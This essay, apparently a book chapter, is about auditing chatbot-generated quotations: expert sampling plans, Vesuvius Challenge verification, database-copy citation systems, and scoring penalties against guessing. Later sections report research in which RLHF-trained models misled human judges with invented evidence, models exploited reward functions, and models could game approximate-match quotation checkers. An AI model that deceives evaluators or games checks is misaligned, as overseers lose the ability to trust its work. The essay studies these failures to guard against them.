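Agents have recently become much better at archival research. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, the historian Humphries (2026) describes asking OpenAI's newest model who drew an anonymous sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William in 1808. Humphries had spent many hours on the question and expected the task to be impossible. In 22 minutes, the model used publicly available sources to identify the artist as a man named Chabot. It also located a little-known document in a paper archive and correctly predicted that the document would prove the identification.

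This answer soon gained independent support. *The Implications of Fast History* (Humphries 2026) reports that a museum curator, Abe Zettek, and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier. They had not published the result or put it online, so the model could not have copied it. Their agreement with the model is much stronger evidence than agreement between two chatbots that may have learned from the same website.

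Humphries also had the model correct an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's account book against 353 images. It used the quantities, prices and totals to find misread figures and finished within a few hours. Two slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, were less thorough. Account books suit this kind of checking unusually well because their sums expose mistakes, so the result can't be assumed to carry over to sermons or diaries, which have no such internal check. Humphries adds that the model's answers can read like riddles, apparently when its evidence is incomplete, so an auditor should ask for a fixed report format that separates what the model found from what it inferred.

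Agents that can read images could check manuscripts that nobody has transcribed, but they may leave out some of the text. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year of using a model to read nineteenth-century registers from the royal prison of Havana. The model was mostly accurate, but it typically erred by omitting something, such as a marginal note, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. An agent that skips marginal notes could report a genuine quotation as missing, or fail to notice that words now printed in a text began as a reader's comment. One safeguard is to have the agent account for every block of writing on the page, including those it can't read, and to have a person look at the image when the quotation might be in a block the agent can't read.

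At 22 minutes each, 1,000 quotations would take about 367 hours of computing, although many agents can work at once and most quotations need far less research than the sketchbook did. An auditor can reduce this time by running an ordinary search first and giving agents only the quotations it doesn't find. If the source exists only on paper, an agent can still suggest which archive and box to ask for, as one did for Chabot, and an archivist can open that box instead of searching the whole collection.

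## Deciding what the few experts should check

Searches, statistical tests and agents leave some quotations that only a specialist can judge. Suppose a report contains 400 quotations from Syriac authors, and a corpus search has matched 280 of them but not the other 120. One Syriacist has agreed to spend 20 hours on the report, which at 15 minutes a quotation is enough to check 80, or a fifth of the total. Fifteen minutes is long enough to open a printed edition, find the reference and read the surrounding pages, but not to order a manuscript from a library.

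### Eighty checks for 400 quotations

The auditor may want to remove as many false quotations as possible or to estimate how many there are, and the best sample depends on the aim. Suppose that 48 of the unmatched quotations and 14 of the matched ones are fabricated, although the auditor doesn't know this. Three ways of using the 80 checks would give these results on average:

| Plan | Unmatched checked | Matched checked | Fabrications found | 95% range for fabrications among the 120 unmatched |
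|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all 400 | 24 | 56 | 12 | 27 to 69 |
| Sample weighted towards the unmatched | 60 | 20 | 25 | 37 to 59 |
| Unmatched quotations only | 80 | 0 | 32 | 41 to 55 |

The weighted sample finds about twice as many fabrications as the simple random sample. Checking only unmatched quotations finds the most, but the auditor learns nothing about 70 percent of the report.

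For estimating the total number of fabrications, a more even split is better. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that each group's share of the checks should be proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p the share of it that is false. This comes to 58.8 for the unmatched quotations and 61.0 for the matched ones, so the specialist should check about 39 and 41. The matched group has few errors, but it is so large that a small error rate in it adds up. An auditor who doesn't know p can estimate it roughly from the first ten checks in each group.

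A program should draw the sample within each group. A specialist left to choose will pick the interesting quotations, and the first 60 in the report may all come from one or two sessions with the same chatbot.

Say the auditor uses the weighted plan, and 24 of the 60 unmatched quotations prove fabricated. The estimate for all 120 is 40 percent, or 48 quotations, with a 95 percent margin of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1))

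With p = 0.4, n = 60 and N = 120, the margin is 8.8 percentage points, so between 37 and 59 of the 120 are probably fabricated. Without the second fraction in the formula, which accounts for the specialist having already read half the group, the range would be 33 to 63. The specialist has found 24 of the fabrications, which leaves between 13 and 35 among the 60 unchecked, unmatched quotations.

### Twenty checks without an error

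Suppose the 20 matched quotations all prove genuine. This sounds reassuring, but a sample of 20 can easily miss a problem. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a guide to small medical trials, gives the upper limit u for an error rate when n checks find no errors:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 checks, u is 13.9 percent. If that share of the 280 matched quotations were false, a random sample of 20 would contain no false ones 5 percent of the time. The auditor therefore can't rule out about 39 fabrications among the matched quotations, nearly as many as the 48 estimated among the unmatched ones.

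The "rule of three" gives a quick approximation of the limit, 3/n, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. By the exact formula, the auditor would need 59 checks without an error to lower the limit to 5 percent, and 299 to reach 1 percent, which is more than the number of matched quotations. A few real errors would raise the number of checks needed. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true rate is 5 percent, it takes 312 checks to get an expected upper limit of 7.5 percent. Those checks would take the Syriacist 78 hours.

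These formulas assume that the sample is a small part of the whole. *Missing data as data* gives an example where the sample is nearly the whole. If 99 percent of a city's people report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10 percent of them is much weaker evidence. An auditor with only 30 matched quotations should have the specialist read them all.

### Quotations that carry the argument

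Random sampling selects quotations without regard to how the report uses them. Under the weighted plan, a matched quotation has a 7 percent chance of being selected, even if the whole conclusion depends on it. The auditor should therefore go through the report first and decide, for each quotation, whether the conclusion would still hold without it.

If 15 quotations fail that test, the specialist should check all of them, whatever the search found. For a matched quotation, the specialist would mainly read the context, since the words may be an opponent's or a later interpolation. The other 65 checks can go to random samples of about 49 unmatched and 16 matched quotations. The margin of error for the unmatched group rises from about 9 to 10 percentage points. If the matched sample contains no errors, the upper limit on that group's error rate rises from 14 to 17 percent. This small loss of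 precision is worth accepting to learn whether the central evidence is sound. The auditor must report the 15 results separately, because quotations chosen for their importance are not a random sample.

Any spare checks could go to quotations on which a panel of models split, since abstention by the panel marks them as doubtful.

### Testing the specialist

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns researchers who find no harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. An auditor can measure how thoroughly a specialist checks quotations by mixing tests into the list, some fabricated and some genuine but obscure. The specialist should know that the list contains tests, but not how many or which quotations they are.

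To prepare a convincing fabrication, the auditor can ask a model to continue a passage from a text that is in print but not online, compare the answer with the printed page, and keep it if the words are wrong. A line from an invented homily would be too easy to catch, because a Syriacist may know that its supposed author wrote no such work. The test also needs genuine quotations, which can come from an edition so recent that no corpus contains it. Without them, a specialist who rejected everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

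If the specialist rejects 18 of 20 fabrications, the estimated sensitivity (the share of fabrications caught) is 90 percent, but the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent.

If the specialist also wrongly rejects one of 20 genuine quotations, the auditor can correct the estimate for both kinds of mistake:

true share = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

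With 40 percent rejected, the corrected share is (0.40 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 41 percent, which is about 49 of the 120 unmatched quotations. The correction hardly changes the estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on sensitivity, which is uncertain. It would be 45 quotations at 99 percent sensitivity and 67 at 68 percent, a range as wide as the one from sampling.

Forty test quotations would take ten hours, half the specialist's time. An auditor who works with the same specialist repeatedly can instead include ten in each of four audits and pool the results. Afterwards the auditor has to remove every invented quotation from the files, or one of them may end up in the finished report.

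### Blind reading and the verdict "cannot tell"

The specialist should receive only the quotation, its reference and any surrounding text the chatbot supplied. A colleague's opinion or a note that the search found nothing would encourage a verdict of "fabricated". The program should also shuffle matched, unmatched and test quotations together, so that their order doesn't reveal which group each belongs to.

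A second reader can catch the first one's mistakes, but people can share errors just as AI checkers do. The only two experts in a field may well be a teacher and student who use the same dictionary. If each misses 10 percent of fabrications, both would miss 1 percent if their errors were independent, but 5.5 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Having both readers check everything would double the work, so the second reader should start with the quotations the argument depends on and those the first reader rejected. Rechecking only the rejected quotations would correct false alarms but not missed fabrications, so the second reader should also check a random sample of the approved ones. Neither reader should see the other's verdicts until both have finished.

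Readers also need a way to say that they don't know. Each verdict should come with evidence that somebody else can examine:

| Verdict | What the reader supplies |
|---|---|
| Genuine | The edition and page, preferably with a photograph |
| Misattributed | The true author and passage |
| Fabricated by altering a real line | The correct wording |
| Fabricated, with no original found | The edition, and how much of it the reader searched |
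| Cannot tell | What would settle the question, such as a manuscript |

A specialist who has to give a page number can hardly approve an invented line just because it sounds right. Requiring one will also produce more verdicts of "cannot tell", which the auditor should not count as genuine or drop. If 24 of the 60 unmatched quotations are fabricated, 26 are genuine and 10 remain undecided, the fabricated share is between 24/60 and 34/60, or 40 to 57 percent. Dropping the undecided ones would give 48 percent, which is right only if they resemble the others, and quotations from inaccessible manuscripts probably don't.

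### Judging ink inside unopened scrolls

The Vesuvius Challenge, a competition in which machine learning recovers text from carbonised scrolls and a few scholars judge the results, has faced a similar problem since 2023. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried the scrolls at Herculaneum, near Naples, and hundreds are still sealed because opening them would destroy them. Competitors start from three-dimensional X-ray scans. People and software trace each layer of papyrus and flatten it into an image, and a model then marks where it detects ink. The ink is usually hard to see in the scan because both it and the charred papyrus are mostly carbon. A panel of papyrologists, who specialise in texts on papyrus, decides which letters are legible.

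The first whole word read in an unopened Herculaneum scroll was *porphyras* ("purple"), which a student named Luke Farritor found in 2023. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023), papyrologists independently identified the same 13 letters. Each rated their certainty about every letter as over 80 percent, 50 to 80 percent, or under 50 percent.

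A second competitor, Youssef Nader, found the same word with a different method. According to the announcement, this was an independent discovery, although Nader chose the spot after seeing Farritor's early results and labelled likely letter shapes by hand to train his model. The agreement is still useful evidence, because Nader did not rely on the cracked texture that Farritor had learned to recognise. A clearer case of independent agreement came in 2025, when two groups recovered the title of another scroll at about the same time. Fine Books Magazine (2025) reports that they worked independently and that the papyrologists then reviewed both images.

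For the $700,000 Grand Prize, competitors had to recover four passages of 140 characters each, with at least 85 percent of the characters legible. According to Vesuvius Challenge (2024), the organisers removed the competitors' names before the papyrologists saw the images. Each papyrologist worked alone, and all of them recovered the most text from the same entry, by Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger, which contained more than 2,000 characters across parts of 15 columns. A technical team, which didn't need to read Greek, separately reran the competitors' code to confirm that it produced those images from the scan, so the papyrologists didn't have to judge the software.

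The main protection against invented letters was that the ink detector never learned letters, words or transcriptions, so it can't complete a half-visible word the way a chatbot would. It examines squares about 0.6 millimetres wide, smaller than any letter it found (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026, *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*). The organisers of the 2023 contest also compared images that different teams' models had made of the same area and found them very similar. But all the teams used flattened surfaces that the organisers' staff had traced, so a tracing error could have affected every entry. Schilliger's software later retraced some of the same areas and found the same ink.

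These precautions did not prevent every invented stroke. In the word for "marvellous", a wavy line ran through the letter mu, where no scribe would have written one. The papyrologists left it out of their transcription, and the line was fainter in images from other models.

The best confirmation came from a new scan of the Grand Prize scroll, with points 2.4 micrometres apart instead of 7.91. Ink was visible in the scan itself as bright deposits 10 to 20 micrometres thick. When Angelotti and colleagues projected this ink onto the flattened papyrus, it matched the 2023 text, "one-to-one" according to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026). The check was not entirely separate from the earlier work, because Nader and several organisers took part and an ink detector trained on hand-labelled images of flattened papyrus served as a rough guide.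 But the organisers have published the scan, so anyone can look for the bright deposits.

The new scan confirms where the ink is, but scholars can still disagree about the Greek. In the draft translation of February 2024, the author writes near the end that "we do [not] refrain from questioning some things". Later that year, the papyrologists who made that draft read the traces they had translated as "refrain" as an adverb meaning "hastily", which changes the meaning of the sentence.

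In 2026 eight papyrologists read all the legible text of another scroll, PHerc. 1667. Angelotti and colleagues list three conditions for accepting a reading. The traced surface had to fit the papyrus layer closely, the letters had to look the same in repeated images, and the papyrologists had to endorse the reading independently or reach a consensus. The last condition is weaker than requiring two blind readings, because a confident colleague can persuade the others in a discussion. The papyrologists did not transcribe the remains of the first three columns because they could not interpret the ink securely.

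The panel also withheld a verdict on a third scroll for almost a month. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026), in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, report that several entries showed the same eight letters, but the traces after them could be a mu, a nu, or an alpha and an iota. A slightly clearer image then showed the middle stroke of an alpha, and the panel agreed. The letters probably belong to a phrase meaning "that which is in itself desirable", which also occurs in Aristotle. The panel had been under some pressure to accept a doubtful letter, because several teams were one to three letters short of the ten required for a $50,000 prize.

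An auditor of chatbot quotations can copy the panel's procedure, including the anonymous entries, separate readings, graded confidence and delayed verdicts. The protection against invented letters doesn't transfer, because the ink detector has no information about words, while a chatbot uses that information to generate text. The auditor also has no scan to improve when a quotation is doubtful, but a photograph of the right manuscript page can serve the same purpose.

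### One check for many readers

A specialist usually emails a verdict to one person, and nobody else can find it. If 30 authors quote the same line of a Syriac homily, a shared register would let one 15-minute check serve them all. Wikiquote, a sister site of Wikipedia, already labels some famous quotations as misattributed or disputed. The Vesuvius Challenge similarly has a public page on the Grand Prize scroll, with the scans, the recovered text and a warning that the region of the title shows no detectable ink, which could save others a fruitless search.

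An entry in a register of quotations would need the original wording, the claimed reference, the verdict with its evidence, the reader's name and the date. If a model supplied the quotation, the entry should also include the model's name. A program could then normalise each new quotation and look it up before anyone asked a specialist to check it.

Recording verified quotations would probably save more time than recording rejected ones. A genuine line has nearly the same wording whenever someone quotes it, whereas models asked for missing biomedical references mostly made up new ones instead of repeating known fakes. Rejected quotations would still be useful as test material for the next specialist.

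The register could avoid spreading rejected quotations across the web by publishing only their fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the words and that nobody can easily turn back into them. Changing one letter changes the whole code, so the program should compute a separate code for every run of five words. An altered copy of a rejected quotation would then still match wherever five words in a row are unchanged.

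A shared register also spreads its mistakes to everyone who uses it. A second reader should therefore check the most consulted entries, and the register should notify earlier users when a verdict changes. Scholars may also want to delay an entry until they have published the text themselves. The page on the Grand Prize scroll mentions a reservation period for publication until June 2027. A register could likewise delay publishing the wording while showing immediately that someone has checked the quotation.

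### Who pays, and what to do about a tie

At an assumed fee of $100 an hour, the Syriacist's 20 hours would cost $2,000, or $25 a quotation. The report's author or publisher should normally pay, since they chose to use a chatbot and will benefit from the correction. A register benefits people who never paid for it, so it needs money from a foundation, a group of libraries or the AI companies, which could use the verdicts to test their models. A learned society could hold the money and choose the readers, so that a company doesn't select the people who judge its product.

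Specialists should receive the same fee whatever they find. A bonus for each fabrication would encourage them to be too suspicious, and they might rush if they were paid per quotation. The Vesuvius Challenge faced this problem when it needed people to trace papyrus layers. It hired staff instead of offering prizes, because rewarding quantity would have lowered quality and because tedious work that takes a long time to learn needs guaranteed pay. Labour for the first text cost more than $100 per square centimetre. Tracing PHerc. 1667 still took about 775 hours, or 25 hours for each of its 31 turns. Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027* announces a prize for reading another complete scroll with no more than eight hours of human input.

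When the only two experts disagree, the auditor should first find out what they disagree about. If they disagree about whether the words are on a page, a photograph of the page will settle it. If they read a damaged letter differently, a better image may help, as it did with the alpha. If they disagree about whether an author could have written such a sentence, there may be no way to decide, and a third opinion from a neighbouring field would add little.

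When experts can't resolve a disagreement, it should stay visible. In one line of the Grand Prize scroll, Daniel Delattre and Robert Fowler read the name Damon, possibly a musician, while Federica Nicolardi and Richard Janko read the word for "alone". Their joint transcription prints "alone" and gives the name in a note, with the initials of the scholars who prefer it. An auditor can do the same by recording both verdicts with their reasons and marking the quotation as disputed. The report may still mention the quotation but should not base a conclusion on it.

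Experts in a small field often have a stake in the answer. The quotation may support their own theory or contradict their edition, or its author may be a rival. An expert may also have helped with the work under review, as Roger Bagnall had with Karen King's article. If the field has only two experts, the auditor may have nobody else to ask, and should therefore record the expert's stake and rely as far as possible on evidence that others can check.

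Some verdicts are easier to check than others. If an expert with a stake in the result finds the quoted words, anybody who knows the alphabet can confirm them from a photograph of the page. If the expert reports that the words aren't there, the auditor has to trust that the search was thorough. For a printed text, a student who reads Syriac slowly could check this by searching the same chapter for the quotation's three rarest words.

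## Making models copy quotations or admit they have none

Specialists would have far less to check if chatbots did not write quotations themselves. When a digital edition contains the source, a program can copy the words from it, and the model only has to choose the passage. When no edition contains what the user wants, the model should answer that it has no quotation. How often it does so depends on how developers train and test it.

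### Printing words that the model never writes

The program needs a collection of editions divided into numbered passages, such as lines or sentences. It then handles a request for a quotation in four steps.

1. The model searches the collection and reads the passages that the search returns.
2. The model chooses a passage and sends the program its identifier, with a start and an end point.
3. The program checks that the passage exists.
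4. The program prints the words from the stored edition, along with the passage reference.

For Virgil's line about the ghost, the model would send something like "Aeneid 2.774, words 1 to 7". It couldn't drop the *-que*, because it wouldn't write out the line.

Models seem to reproduce source identifiers more accurately than wording. *VetScore* (2026), a study of AI answers to veterinary questions, found that only 42 percent of the excerpts quoted by one small model, Mistral Small 4, matched the source exactly. Most of the mismatches in the study were faithful paraphrases or differences in formatting. Even the worst model cited a nonexistent source identifier only 2 percent of the time.

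Start and end points are riskier because models can miscount. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three *d*s in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The program should show a number beside each word, or accept only whole lines and sentences. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system, LongCite, that trains models to cite sentences by number.

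The program should also reject any words in quotation marks that it did not print itself, since a model could still type an invented line next to a real one. In a book or article, the identifier should stay in the file until publication so that the program can print the words again after the last edit. That would have protected Rosenbaum's genuine quotations from the AI tools that he believes "fixed" them.

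### Szeider's system for references

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2025) describes a system of this kind for bibliographic references. It connects a chatbot to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications. A researcher writes a rough reference such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and the model searches for the paper and sends the matching record's key to a server. The server fetches the record, changes only the label the researcher will use to cite it, and later writes all the records to a file. The model receives the file's location but never handles the exported records. It sends each key as soon as it finds the paper, because it might garble a key recalled from earlier in the conversation.

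Szeider tested the system on 104 papers from DBLP, with descriptions as vague as "hybrid algorithm paper on auvs task by Sun 2024". Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked them up in three ways. These are the averages of three runs:

| Result | Web search only | DBLP, model types the record | DBLP, server copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
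| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model changed the name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad" and invented page numbers. When it could search DBLP, it stopped inventing details, even if it typed the record itself. But when it typed the records, it left out details in more than a third of them, and only direct copying prevented that. Leaving a page number out of a record is like leaving a word out of a quotation.

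Copying did not reduce how often the model picked the wrong paper, because a description like "Chaki ieee25" fits several. In ordinary use, the model could ask the researcher to choose. But the test also favoured the system, because every paper came from DBLP and coverage was therefore complete. Coverage of Syriac homilies won't be.

Making models copy quotations or admit they have none is worthwhile even for famous works. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that models invent references even though a published paper usually appears many times on the web. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

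### What has to change for quotations

DBLP has one record for each publication, but a text can exist in several versions. The identifier therefore has to specify the edition, and the program should print the edition's note when manuscripts differ. If a user asks how Mark introduces his opening quotation, the answer should include both "in Isaiah the prophet" and "in the prophets". Many digital texts leave out the printed edition's notes, so somebody would have to add them. Without them, a program that draws on the King James Bible would print the Comma Johanneum with a correct reference but no warning that the passage is disputed.

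Passage numbers are also easier to confuse than DBLP's keys, which contain letters from the authors' names. A garbled key will usually match nothing, and Szeider's server then reports an error. But if the model sends 2.747 instead of 2.774, the program will print a real line of Virgil that has nothing to do with the ghost. To catch such mistakes, the model could also send one distinctive word from the passage, and the program could refuse to print any passage that lacks it.

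Copyright limits what a collection can hold. An ancient author's words are free to use, but an editor's reconstruction of them may not be. German law, for example, protects scholarly editions of old texts for 25 years. A publisher that won't allow downloads of an edition could still run the program on its own server and release only the 25 words requested, with a daily limit to stop users from copying the whole book. This would also suit modern diaries and translations.

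For a manuscript that nobody has transcribed, the program can show a photograph of the passage. Many libraries publish their photographs through IIIF, a standard that lets a program request any rectangle on a page. The model would send the program a folio and the position of the lines. A machine transcription could appear underneath, clearly labelled as such, since even a good system may misread many of the signs. If there is no photograph, the program can give only a shelf mark or a box number, and the answer should contain no quotation.

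### Errors that survive copying

The model can choose the wrong passage. Virgil uses the line about the ghost again at 3.48, where Aeneas hears a dead man's voice from a burial mound. If the model cites 3.48 for the scene in Troy, every word will be right, so comparing words won't reveal the mistake. Printing the surrounding lines would let a reader notice it.

The model can also cut a passage misleadingly, for example by quoting "There is no God" without the preceding words, "The fool hath said in his heart". The program can prevent the crudest cuts by extending every quotation to a full sentence, though this won't help when the author refutes the sentence a page later. Ellipses are especially risky because they can hide a "not". *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, halves the score of a quotation whose matching pieces are scattered across the source. A similar rule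 could flag a quotation assembled from distant sentences.

A genuine quotation may also fail to support the claim it accompanies. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached one to 98.0 percent of its claims, but another model, used as a judge, rated only 37.1 percent as fully supported and nearly all the rest as partially supported. For GPT-5.4, 75.6 percent were fully supported. When a program searched the same sections for additional quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1 percent, so the sections usually contained the evidence, but the model had quoted too little of it.

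Finally, the translation can be wrong. The program reproduces the Syriac exactly, but most readers will look only at the English underneath, which the model wrote. If a published translation exists, the program can print the matching passage from it in the same way. Otherwise, it should label the English as the model's own. An auditor would still have to check that English, and readers may trust it too much because the Syriac above it is authentic.

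### Why training rewards guessing

Even with this tool, a model can still write a line from memory when no stored passage fits. Dezső had asked fellow Sanskritists whether fabrication was an essential feature of language models. Daniel Simpson replied that it was "apparently a feature not a bug", and cited the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that a developer can avoid errors with a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know".

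Later training could teach models to reply this way, but most popular tests score a guess above an admission of ignorance. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. Connecting a model to a search engine reduces errors but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than a refusal when the search fails.

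Human ratings can have the same effect, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues, because people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

An experiment in the 2026 paper shows why developers may be reluctant to change this. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice, then decline if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, which would look like a decline on most rankings. But when each wrong answer lost a point, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

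### Taking three points off for a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only when p is more than 0.75. With a penalty of L points, answering pays when p is more than L/(L + 1), so a penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent and a penalty of 9 gives 90 percent. (The 2025 paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75 percent, but its own formula gives 3.)

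To see the effect on quotations, imagine a chatbot that receives 100 requests for lines from old texts. Forty are for famous lines, so it has a 95 percent chance of quoting each one correctly. For each of the other 60, the chance is 10 percent.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 44 | 56 | 44 | −124 |
| Answer only the famous 40 | 38 | 2 | 38 | 32 |

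Under ordinary scoring, the first policy scores six points higher but produces 54 more false quotations. A threshold of 75 percent is still too low for scholarly work, because a model could answer with nearly a one in four chance that the quotation is false. A threshold of 95 percent requires a penalty of 19.

Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can take it into account. When they did this, the four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check for consistent answers, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that always declined would have scored higher. Newer models may do better.

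### How often current models guess

The most recent figures on guessing come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model that always guesses would score close to 100 percent. In the late 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent.

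OpenAI's models guess much more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the company's guessing rate had fallen from 92 to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which in effect takes off one point for each wrong answer. Working back from the published results gives approximate figures for two of the leading models:

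| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has more knowledge, but Gemini 4 Carbon looks safer for a user who would rather have no quotation than a false one. The last row is hypothetical, since the models might have declined more often if the test had imposed that penalty.

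The test covers facts in subjects such as law, health, business, software and the humanities, but not quotations. A model that declines to answer when it lacks a date may still produce 25 words of plausible Sanskrit when asked for a quotation. An auditor can measure this directly by asking for lines from texts that are not online and counting how often the model declines.

### From hurried judges to automatic checks

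Developers could use audit results to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the outcome depends on how the answers are scored.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training models on a reward meant to reflect human approval made them better at convincing human judges, but no better at the tasks, which were answering questions about long passages and writing programs. The judges, who had three to ten minutes to assess the answers, accepted wrong ones more often after the training. Some of the models' arguments relied on selective or invented evidence, which is very close to fabricating a quotation.

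In a follow-up experiment, the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations were unconvincing, so many judges chose "unsure". Even a model trained to quote accurately would therefore need to supply a page that a reader can open.

The models in that study are now old, and much later work uses rewards that a program can calculate. These don't depend on a hurried judge, but a model can still exploit the scoring. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), researchers used an error-free checker to train a small model to pick the smallest set of features sufficient for a result. Their first reward gave more weight to including the right features than to leaving out unnecessary ones. During training the reward rose by 0.012, but the share of exactly right answers fell from 58 to 33 percent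 because the model added surplus features. The researchers then changed the reward to penalize each surplus feature. A model rewarded for including the right words might similarly learn to quote the whole page.

### What a quotation checker would reward

The simplest reward for quotations would give 1 point if a search finds the words at the stated reference, 0 if the model declines and −3 if the search finds nothing. But the search also misses genuine quotations. It finds a share cr of them, the product of the corpus's coverage and the program's recall. If fabrications never match, a quotation with a probability p of being genuine earns a positive reward on average only when

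p × cr > 0.75

In the nearly complete corpus described earlier, cr is 0.94, so the model should answer when it is at least 80 percent sure. In the thin corpus, cr is only 0.285, so even a quotation that is certainly genuine has an expected score of 0.285 − 3 × 0.715, or −1.86. Training on this reward would teach the model to quote only what the checker can find, so it would quote Virgil more often and homilies less often. It would stop offering genuine quotations that scholars cannot easily find elsewhere.

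If quotations from undigitised works weren't scored, a model could attribute invented quotations to those works without penalty, so experts would have to check a sample. If they check one such quotation in 20 at random, multiplying its score by 20 keeps the average reward the same as if they checked them all, but makes training noisier. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 checks would take 250 hours.

A match also doesn't show that a quotation is relevant. A model could earn points with stock phrases, such as the Quran's "O you who believe", or with a real line that doesn't answer the question. Developers would need to score relevance separately, probably with another language model, and a model in training can learn to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses too.

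A model can also exploit approximate matching. Most of the false quotations that the GPT-4o checker in IslamicEval accepted closely resembled real text, and training against such a checker would make near-copies more common. An auditor should therefore test a model with a different checker from the one used to train it, and should keep some works out of the training questions.

### Experiments with quoting and declining

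Few researchers have trained models to quote. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on making models show their evidence. Three quarters of the papers were about citations and only 13 percent were about quotations. Reinforcement learning was less common than training on examples.

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a model that drafts special education plans and has to include parents' concerns in their own words. Training on examples raised the share of exact quotations from 25.0 to 81.0 percent on ten test interviews, and the share was between 87 and 90 percent on a larger set. Without such training, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0 percent and GPT-5.4 only 46.9 percent, or 59.4 percent ignoring differences in punctuation. All these models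 were given the interview. A program that prints the words from the file would have made no copying errors, so training is more useful for teaching models to choose the right passage and to decline when there is none.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the missing reference in a passage. The model searches for papers and must select one that it has retrieved, so it can't invent a title. It makes eight attempts at each passage, and training favours those that end with the right paper. But the reward is all or nothing, with no separate credit for declining to answer, so guessing never scores lower than declining.

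*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a model in two stages. The first rewards correct answers and citations that support them. The second rewards the model for refusing when the documents don't contain enough information. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) instead uses instructions without a reward, telling a model to extract exact passages that answer a question and to return an empty list for any document that has none.

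Nobody seems to have combined these ideas for ancient or archival texts, although the training material exists. A developer could take sentences from scholarly articles, remove the quotations and have the model give the identifier of the missing passage. In half the cases, the developer would also remove that passage from the collection, so that declining was the right response. The scores could be 1, 0 and −3. Because a program prints the quoted words, the model would gain nothing by imitating an author's style. Sometimes another passage might suit the sentence equally well, and the program would wrongly penalise the model for choosing it. A specialist could estimate how often that happens by reading a random sample of the penalised answers.
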